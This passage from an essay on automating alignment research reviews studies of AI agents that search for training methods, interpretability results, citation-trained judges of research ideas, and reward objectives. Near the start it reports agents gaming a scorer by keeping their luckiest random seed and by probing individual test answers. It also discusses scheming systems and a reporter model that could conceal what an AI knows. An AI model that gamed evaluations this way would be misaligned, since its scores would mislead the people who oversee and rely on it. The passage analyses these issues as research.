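Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The comparison is not quite even, because the agents could invent new methods and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Nobody on the team had foreseen these tricks.

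The methods' results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they measured the model's own preferences too crudely. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data used in the search.

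Wen and colleagues compared two ways of starting the team. In one, they gave each agent a broad research direction of its own. In the other, the agents chose their own directions and soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The team with assigned directions kept trying varied approaches, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The comparison included only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck.

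Some directions may have failed only because the tools were immature. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly did badly because the models were small, and Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. Scores from small models can't show whether they would. But the agents could also read the logs of a failed run, so if training broke down because of a bad setting, they could correct it and try again. A search that only compares scores might have dropped the whole direction.

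### Ten problems with benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent wrote up a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero if any one of them failed to improve.

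The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on larger models and on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. Combining benchmarks seems to have been important. One team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, it closed the gap by only 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

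Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, averaging 2.5 years of experience, to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top one would score more than two and a half standard deviations above its true value. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

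Unlike the April trial, the study offers some evidence that the approach can work on larger systems. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% in an automated audit of the same ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

The agents used very similar methods within each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on better answers it had written itself. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the published literature, in which one method tends to dominate. On two of the ten problems, though, the agents switched to a different kind of training about halfway through, once it scored better.

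Chen and colleagues report that more varied search was not associated with more success. Their evidence is that variety stayed level or fell slightly during a run while the best score kept improving. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far can never fall. They also found that the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, when the search was slightly more varied. But early gains are usually the easiest, however varied the search is.

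The agents also did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's written idea as they did in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

### Variety that lasted and variety that did not

The two studies seem to conflict on whether variety helps. Giving each agent its own direction clearly helped in the April study but not in the August one. Chen and colleagues tested this most directly on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They ran three types of team seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams with one human idea shared by all five agents, and teams with a different human idea for each agent. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the differences were within the margin of error.

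The teams with five ideas soon lost their variety. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of recent methods, which is 0 bits if all are of one kind and 3 bits if eight kinds are equally common. These teams started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for the teams that shared one idea. The advantage was gone after about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run every type of team was near 0.4 bits, roughly what ten methods of one kind and one of another would give.

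The August study tested variety only at the start, since its agents could drop the human idea after a fair try and could see on a shared leaderboard what was winning. The April study tested variety that lasted. The August agents also began with a literature survey, which probably led them to a good method for a well-studied problem. Lasting variety seems likely to be worth more when nobody yet knows what works, but neither study tested this.

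Both studies also judged variety by the final score. If an agent had spent the whole run on an idea that would succeed only with better models, its work would have counted as waste in both.

An experiment that required novel methods bears more directly on what a score overlooks. Chen and colleagues reran two of the problems and let the agents train a method only if another model, after searching the literature, rated it surprising enough. They then audited the winning methods by having a model invent new situations and look for bad behaviour.

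| Problem | Winner's novelty, free choice | Winner's novelty, compulsory | Benchmark score of the novel method | Audit of the novel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | Higher | Worse |
| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | About the same | Much safer |

The human ideas scored 36 and 41 on the same scale of 1 to 100. The experiment had too few runs to show whether novelty helps. But in both cases the benchmark score poorly predicted which method was safer. For power seeking, the score gave no reason to prefer a method that turned out to be much better.

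### Who steers the research

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that have benchmarks. They describe other problems, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, as hard to supervise. So an idea can be excluded before any agent starts work because nobody has a way to score it.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. They also include steering a body of research, which means judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

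They expect AI agents to make these problems worse, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same errors, so ten papers by such agents may provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten papers each test whether a new system is scheming. A safe system always passes, a scheming one passes each test half the time, and this system passes all ten. A reader who started at even odds and treats the tests as independent would now put the chance of scheming at 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and a scheming system passes every test if the assumption is false. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. Passing a hundred more tests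 that rely on the assumption would barely change that figure, while passing one test that doesn't rely on it would roughly halve it.

A second line of alignment research can be worth keeping even if it never scores as well as the first, because it fails for different reasons. Neither Anthropic study measured this benefit.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, as an example of a field misjudging its research directions. They say physicists accepted it despite a lack of supporting evidence, which is a little unfair, since light behaves like a wave and every other known wave travelled through something. Their larger point is that physics recovered because experiments kept correcting it, whereas in alignment an overconfident assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. The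 paper argues this without measuring how often such mistakes happen or how strongly agents' errors are correlated.

### Automating the checkable work first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In 2025 he sorted research by how people can check it. Some research aims to improve a number, and some is like ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics eventually settle most disputes. The rest is conceptual, which means people can only check it by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions.

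Carlsmith proposes to start by automating the kinds of alignment research whose results can be checked. If agents matched the best humans at experimental work, they could run huge numbers of experiments to improve the tools for evaluating other research. For example, they could study how behaviour learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones, or improve methods for looking inside a model. With better tools, people might then be able to trust AI systems with conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks this first stage probably doesn't require a major conceptual advance that experiments can't test, but doesn't rule that out.

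Wen and colleagues argue for the same order of work on practical grounds. If agents take over well-defined problems, people will have more time for vague and risky ones. That would help ideas that do not score well on any measure, provided laboratories let their staff spend the time that way.

One reader answered Carlsmith with an example from neuroscience. Two methods of measuring how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical signal gave about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds, and repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The reader said that one group had made a false assumption about what it was measuring, and that noticing such a mistake takes conceptual thought even in ordinary biology. Carlsmith replied that an experiment can probably check the explanation once someone has suggested it. The reader accepted this only in part, because a person can usually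 confirm a gap that a model points out in a theory, but nobody can confirm a model's report that there are no gaps.

The reader's point applies to lost ideas, because checking a model's proposals, however carefully, gives no information about the proposals it never makes. Carlsmith answered that AI companies face the same difficulty when they ask a model for a better network design, and that they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Another reader doubted that alignment would benefit equally from a solution, because AI companies can fall back on measures such as revenue and can recover from a failure, while alignment researchers may be able to do neither. Carlsmith agreed that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate.

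Carlsmith's plan also requires that a model trained on checkable work still be able and willing to do work that can't be checked. The experiments with number puzzles suggest that a model may keep the ability, but that people or an earlier copy of the model may have to propose the directions.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, researchers recently had to decide what to do with an idea that scored badly.

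At each step, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Many researchers suspect that the concepts a model uses correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, and that only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to find them. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

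where b is constant, each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, and each f, which is never negative, gives the strength of that direction in x. Training typically minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the f's, which makes nearly all of them zero. Researchers then look at the texts for which a particular f is large and try to say what concept it stands for.

A linear probe is much simpler. It computes w·x + c, a weighted sum of the activations x plus a constant c, and a positive result means yes. A researcher finds the weights w by training on labelled examples.

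In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on the practical task of recognising prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included new ways of disguising the harm. They expected SAEs to do better on the new prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

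The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new prompts, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team find accidental differences in the data, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

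The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. They said this experiment alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups were finding much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the performance of SAEs using simple methods, even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how apparent gains kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. Later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

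It is still unclear whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or has one that the SAE missed. Smith and colleagues could not tell, and they write that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones. They also doubt whether networks contain a definite set of "true concepts" for better SAEs to find.

Earlier, in 2024, the DeepMind team had scored SAEs differently, by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this a serious mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Because the score was easy to improve, people kept working on SAEs until harder tests led some of them to stop.

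### Usefulness or understanding

By late 2025 the DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, had also turned away from its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now uses proxy tasks, practical tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods and designing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a simple adjustment to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

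Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and cites progress in finding simple circuits in networks trained to have few connections. These networks need far more compute than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so they would do worse on almost any standard benchmark. They are a better example than SAEs of an idea that does poorly on most current metrics.

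A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to choosing research by its expected use, arguing that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest practical steps. The objection cites only two famous successes, so it can't show how often research without a foreseeable use succeeds.

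*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that researchers judge interpretability methods against methods that ignore the model's internals, even though interpretability takes extra work. The research that survives is then whatever won that comparison, whether or not it explained anything. Premise 3 describes the same kind of filter, but applied by a training algorithm instead of by people.

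The DeepMind team applied it with some care. They wrote that ambitious work might still succeed and should not stop, kept SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said that major progress on the known faults could bring them back to SAE research. A model trained by RLVR on the same comparison would simply have become less likely to propose SAEs, and might not have noticed if someone fixed the faults.

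Lakatos's criterion mostly supports the team's decision. Their forecast about new prompts was a proper test, and SAEs failed it. Further training on chat data was a reasonable repair, but it recovered only half the loss. Better reconstruction of activations would not count as progress on its own. A better sign was that a variant called the Matryoshka SAE greatly reduced a known fault, in which a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a general one. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "snake" because another feature already covers snakes.

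Laudan's rate of progress depends on which problems one counts. In 2024, SAEs were quickly getting better at reconstructing activations, but they had solved hardly any practical problems that simpler methods could not.

The expected-value rule is more useful here because it applies to each additional researcher. Smith and colleagues thought that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs, but that further work on the basic limits of SAEs was valuable. Both can be true if many people are already doing similar work. Ways of training SAEs with less compute would strengthen the case for them, since the compute that training requires is one of their main disadvantages.

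### Work with no benchmark

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has a programme that is further from any benchmark. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Chen and colleagues name as hard to supervise.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, though the AI might know that the diamond was gone. To find out, the owners train a "reporter", a program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about the vault. They can reward only answers they can check. One possible reporter answers with what the AI knows, while another answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers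 whenever the owners can tell what happened, so scores on those cases can't distinguish them.

Astronomers faced the same problem with Copernicus's and Brahe's systems, and solved it by finding something else to measure. ARC's researchers hoped instead to find a training method that selects the honest reporter even where nobody can check its answers.

In much of the early work, researchers proposed a method and then tried to imagine an AI system for which it would fail. One plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. This test is demanding, but it doesn't measure partial progress, so an agent could earn a reward only for a complete solution, if anyone could recognise one.

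ARC has since looked for mathematical ways to explain a network's behaviour without a full proof, and some of that work can be tested. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating how often a language model produces a very rare output. One approach extrapolates from the model's activations, and another searches for inputs that make the output more likely. Both beat plain random sampling, but the search methods did best. An agent rewarded for accuracy would have chosen the search methods. Extrapolation is still interesting because it might work when nobody can find the dangerous input, which the test did not cover.

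ARC's programme does badly by any criterion based on its record. It has solved few problems, though few people have worked on it, so it scores low on Laudan's measure, the rate at which a programme solves problems. It has also made hardly any of the successful predictions of new facts about AI systems that Lakatos would ask for.

The programme fares better on accounts that judge theories by their promise. It addresses a failure that better tests of behaviour cannot detect, and it has had a definite plan for developing its ideas. It is also cheap, having needed only a small group of theorists and very little computing. But much the same could have been said for the vortex theory of the atom, which turned out to be wrong.

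The possible gain from a failure is easier to defend. If ARC showed that no training method can reliably pick out the honest reporter, developers would know not to rely on a model's account of things they can't check. A small programme could therefore be worth its cost even if it is very unlikely to succeed, though developers would learn much less if ARC just ran out of ideas.

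## Training models to judge which ideas are promising

A right idea may not have good results yet. One remedy is to train a second model to estimate how much an idea will matter later, so that a developer could reward the AI researcher for ideas with high estimates instead of for its results. Patel suggested something like this to Nielsen, who doubted that taste learned from past science would help where science is stuck. In 2026, three groups built such models, all relying at least partly on citations.

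### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 2.1 million preprints from before 2025. Older papers and papers in crowded fields collect more citations regardless of merit, so the researchers paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the larger citation count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

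A language model called the judge reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons about them in writing and predicts which has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The judge's own training is therefore also outcome-verified, with the citation count as the verifier.

The researchers then used the judge to train a second model, the proposer, which reads the abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with every other idea in the group, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, for example, an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7. Comparing ideas is easier than scoring each one separately, but some ideas always earn a reward, even if the whole group is poor.

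The best judge, which has 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of the test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the judge picked the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, it scored 83.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, so a good general-purpose model can already judge these pairs almost as well.

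The results for the proposer are harder to interpret. Nobody carried out its ideas. Instead, three other language models compared them with ideas from its untrained version, and by majority vote the trained version won 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from a judge with no citation training, the proposer still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to produce ideas that language models prefer, and the citation data added 8.5 percentage points.

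Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can be expected to receive over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …,

where cₜ is the number of new citations in year t and E means the expected value. The sum has no end date, so a paper that everyone ignores for fifty years can still have a very high impact. The labels do have an end date. For the papers from 2025, the researchers used citation counts from 22 July 2026, when the papers had been out for roughly 7 to 19 months. They acknowledge that some papers with high potential receive few citations at first.

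### Longer windows and harder comparisons

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, measured citations over a longer period. They took computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, counted each paper's citations in March 2026 and divided the count by the paper's age. They sorted the papers into five classes, from almost no citations to at least 40 a year. Their judge reads only a paper's research goal and its idea for reaching that goal, which another model extracts, leaving out the results. Kale and colleagues criticise the earlier judge for comparing papers with different goals, which could let it rely on a topic's popularity or on how impressive the results sound in the abstract.

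Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, combined citations with peer reviews and with artificial examples, such as ideas that they had deliberately made worse in one respect. Their model gives each idea a number r, and the training assumes that

probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%.

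The three sets of results look very different, mostly because the tests differ.

| | Tong and colleagues | Kale and colleagues | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | Titles and abstracts | A goal and an idea | A research plan |
| What it predicts | Which paper has more citations | Which of five citation classes | Which idea has more citations |
| Age of the test papers | About 7 to 19 months | About 1 to 16 years | At most 18 months |
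| Accuracy | 83.1% | 48.0% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 25% | About 20% | 50% |

Xin and colleagues also tried the judge from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* on their own test. It picked the more cited idea 60.6% of the time. It scored 51.6% at telling a conference's accepted papers from its rejected ones, about the same as guessing. Yet Tong and colleagues had reported 88.5% on pairs of conference papers with different review scores.

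The most likely explanation is that their judge had read abstracts, which usually report how well a method worked. Xin and colleagues removed the results and left only the plan. Someone deciding what to work on has only the plan, so the lower figure better indicates how useful the judge would be. Their own model did better on the accepted and rejected papers, but it still chose the right one only 67.8% of the time.

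### Agreement with researchers

Another way to train or test a judge is to ask experts which ideas they prefer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for alignment and other AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5.

At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time. Each researcher then discussed the proposals with a partner and could change their scores. After that, preferences that a researcher was highly confident in matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. Some of the earlier disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others came from misreading the text.

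The final test has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and the other models' scores were within the range that chance could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little.

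Some of the failures had little to do with taste. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs where the questions differed, Fable 5 scored 69%. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

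*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a narrower task, which is to judge whether a proposal's method is viable before anyone uses time and computing on it. It contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, labelled with the soundness scores that reviewers gave the papers. Soundness is a fairer standard for a theory that predicts less well than its rivals, because even an unlikely theory can have a well-designed test. An expert in 1930 could have rejected Wegener's longitude measurements as too imprecise while approving du Toit's comparison of rocks on two continents.

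Models do much better when they can learn quickly whether a choice was good. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning problems and let them choose a series of experiments for a separate coding agent to run. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. Efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The experiments returned results within days, so *TasteVal* measures how well a model chooses the next experiment on a fixed problem. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model would choose a problem that takes thirty years to prove worthwhile.

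### Papers that wake up late

Some papers go almost unnoticed for years and then become widely cited. Anthony van Raan, who studies citation patterns, called them "sleeping beauties" in 2004. One of his examples is a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans. It attracted little attention until the mid-1990s, when Joseph Polchinski's work on string theory made it useful.

By a strict definition, such papers are very rare. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield reported in 2004 that only 60 of about 450,000 papers published in 1980 (1.3 in 10,000) had been neglected at first and heavily cited later. But they could follow the papers for only about two decades, so they would have missed any that were neglected for longer.

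In 2015, Qing Ke and colleagues scored 22 million papers, some more than a century old, on how late their recognition came. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they divided the paper's shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0, while one with no citations for twenty years and then 100 in the next scores 950.

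"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties, papers whose citations take off only after a long delay, and ordinary papers. The delays vary gradually. One of the highest scores for delayed recognition belongs to a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide. Its citations took off about half a century later, after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

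A judge trained on citation counts would learn to treat such papers as failures for as long as they are rarely cited. Suppose paper A gets 3 citations a year for ten years and then none, while paper B gets one every five years for thirty years and then 20 a year. The rule that *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses to decide which pairs to keep would label them as follows.

| Years since publication | A's citations | B's citations | Label |
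|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 2 | A is better |
| 30 | 30 | 6 | A is better |
| 31 | 30 | 26 | No label, because the gap is below 8 |
| 32 | 30 | 46 | B is better |

Requiring a large gap removes close cases, but for most of the first thirty years this pair easily meets that requirement with the wrong label. Dividing citations by age doesn't solve the problem either. After 40 years, B is getting 20 citations a year, but its total of 206 averages only about 5 a year, which would barely put it in the middle of the five classes that Kale and colleagues use.

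The error would not show up in the accuracy figures. If 1.3 in 10,000 papers are sleeping beauties, about 2.6 in 10,000 pairs contain one. A judge that got all of those pairs wrong and every other pair right would be 99.97% accurate.

However, many sleeping beauties are not the kind of neglected truth at issue here. Nobody thought the graphite oxide recipe was wrong, but most people had no use for it, and a judge could not have predicted graphene from the 1958 paper. Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance in peas is a closer example. He published it in 1866 and biologists largely ignored it until 1900, so it would have counted as a failure even with a thirty-year window.

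Citations also have an advantage over a test of predictions, because a theory can attract plenty of attention while it predicts badly. Chemists argued about Prout's hypothesis for decades, and geologists wrote a great deal about Wegener's, much of it hostile. A reward based on citations might have kept both theories going when a reward for accuracy would not have. But a citation only shows that someone found a paper worth discussing, so the same reward would also have favoured the vortex atom, a false theory that many physicists admired. A citation reward gives the least protection to ideas that nobody discusses.

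### How a judge turns a majority into a rule

Training on experts' preferences raises a similar problem, because experts usually prefer ideas that fit what they already believe. A panel of American geologists in 1930 would probably have chosen a project on sunken land bridges over one on drifting continents. A model trained to predict their choices would have done the same and scored well on any test based on such a panel.

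The methods that make experts' labels more reliable can make this worse. For *TASTE*, the researchers talked through their disagreements, and the final test includes only clear preferences held with strong confidence. This is a sensible way to remove careless errors, but it is also likely to remove many comparisons involving theories that competent people disagree about, as they did about continental drift. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often just noted which techniques particular people liked.

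Training on an accurate record of expert disagreement can still lead to uniform proposals. Suppose 70% of experts prefer idea A to idea B. The formula in *IDEAREWARD* represents this by making r(A) larger than r(B) by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the 30% who disagreed are still reflected in the scores. But if these scores are used as rewards, a proposer gets a higher reward for A every time, and continued training can push nearly all of its proposals towards A. In a human field, the dissenting 30% might have kept working on B.

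The judge undervalues long shots even if it has no bias towards current opinion. Suppose one idea has a 2% chance of earning 10,000 citations and otherwise earns none, while another reliably earns 50. The first has an expected total of 200, so by the definition in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* it has four times the impact. But the labels are based only on the citations each paper actually received. The second idea has more in 98% of such pairs, so a judge rewarded for picking the more-cited paper learns to choose it. Counting citations over a longer period would not change this. To value the first idea correctly, the judge would have to predict the number of citations instead of which paper gets more, and the training data would need enough of the rare successes for it to learn how large they are.

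### Teaching patience with old papers

Despite these faults, delayed outcomes carry information that immediate scores lack. A benchmark result shows how well an idea works now, while a record of the next ten years also shows whether other people improved it. Even an imperfect forecast of that record could be worth adding to a reward.

With old papers, a laboratory also doesn't have to wait to find out which ideas succeeded. It could ask a model to predict which ideas from 1950 would succeed and reward correct predictions immediately. A model might learn from thousands of such cases that certain failures, such as a missing mechanism or a measurement beyond the reach of current instruments, are often temporary.

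The model would have to make its predictions without hindsight. Kale and colleagues built their judge on a language model from 2025, which had very probably learned that neural networks succeeded after 2012, so it could rate a neural network paper from 2010 highly without foresight. Their test papers also come from the same years as their training papers, so the judge could learn which topics did well in each year. Tong and colleagues avoided hindsight in one check by using only papers published after their base models came out, but those papers had little time to collect citations. Predicting long-term outcomes without hindsight requires a model trained only on old text, which would probably be weaker because less text survives from earlier periods.

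The outcome should also be something other than popularity, such as whether an idea's central claim survived in later science, which historians or a model with modern knowledge could judge. The cases would have to include ideas that were less predictive than their rivals and turned out to be wrong, because a model trained only on Copernicus, Prout and Wegener would learn that every failing theory deserves more time.

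There may be too few successes to learn from. In the earlier invented example, only 10 of 1,000 lagging theories are right, so a judge that rejects all of them is 99% accurate but finds none of the right ones. A better test is to have the judge choose 100 theories for further work and count how many of the 10 it finds. Random choice would find one on average. A judge that found four would do four times as well, although 96 of its 100 choices would still be wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on the resources the work requires and the value of a success, as in the expected-value rule for pursuit.

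With real history, even this test would be unreliable. With only ten successes to find, a judge choosing at random would find four or more about 1% of the time, so a laboratory that tried a few hundred judges could expect some to do this well by luck. Successes also come in clusters. When geologists accepted continental drift in the 1960s, many older papers on it were vindicated together, but they count as only one example of when to be patient.

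Finally, the lesson would have to carry over to new fields. With a thirty-year horizon, the most recent ideas available in 2026 date from 1996, long before anyone was trying to align a large language model. A model would have to learn patience with alignment ideas from examples in physics, chemistry or geology. The citation judges offer a little evidence about how well taste transfers between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics papers rose by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 when they trained it on papers from every field.

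## Rewards that favour exploration and progress

A developer can also keep the same verifier and change how training uses its scores. Ordinary training raises the average score of a model's attempts. A researcher usually cares more about the best attempt, because one success can make up for a hundred failures. Several recent methods therefore reward the highest scores, surprising attempts, variety or improvement.

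How much it helps to reward exploration and progress depends on why a right theory is behind. The reason may be a worse fit to the data, a false background assumption, the lack of a distinctive prediction that anyone can test yet, or immature tools.

### Training for the best attempt

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a language model on one research problem at a time. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, a program scored them, and training adjusted the model. The researchers wanted only the best solution, so it didn't matter if the model became worse at everything else. They replaced the average score with what they call an entropic objective:

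J = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β sets how much extra weight high scores get. (They leave out the factor 1/β, which makes no difference to the best policy when β is fixed. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, include it.) When β is close to 0, J is the ordinary average. As β grows, J approaches the highest score the model can get.

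Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while a risky one scores 0.9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.5 and 0.09, so ordinary training favours the safe idea. With β = 10, J is still 0.5 for the safe idea, but for the risky one it is

(1/10) × log(0.1 × e⁹ + 0.9 × e⁰) = log(811.2)/10 ≈ 0.67,

so training favours the risky idea. The preference switches when β is about 5.6.

The method set records on most of the problems the researchers tried, at about $500 per problem. On a 1955 problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. For an operation used in predicting protein structures, it wrote a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It would also have won two past programming contests. It set no record on a second inequality, and on another chip-programming task it did no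 better than the best human.

Letting the model build on its earlier solutions contributed more to this success than the entropic objective did, at least on the protein operation. The full method reached 1,203 microseconds there. Training on the average score instead gave 1,986, while keeping the entropic objective but starting every attempt from scratch gave 5,274.

The objective can't help a theory that scores a little lower every time. The table adds a lagging theory that always scores 0.4. Its last column shows the ratio of the weight training gives one attempt at the safe idea to the weight it gives one attempt at the lagging theory. This ratio is exp(0.1β).

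| β | J of safe idea | J of risky idea | J of lagging theory | Weight of safe over lagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 148 |

A larger β helps the risky idea but hurts the lagging theory. Copernicus's theory lagged behind Brahe's in 1590 because the missing parallax counted against it, however skilfully an astronomer developed the theory. If a theory always scores below its rival, any reward that rises with the score will favour the rival.

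The entropic objective also doesn't change which of two ideas wins when the verifier only passes or fails them, because J then depends only on the pass rate and is higher for the idea that passes more often. Yuksekgonul and colleagues apply the method only to problems with a graded score.

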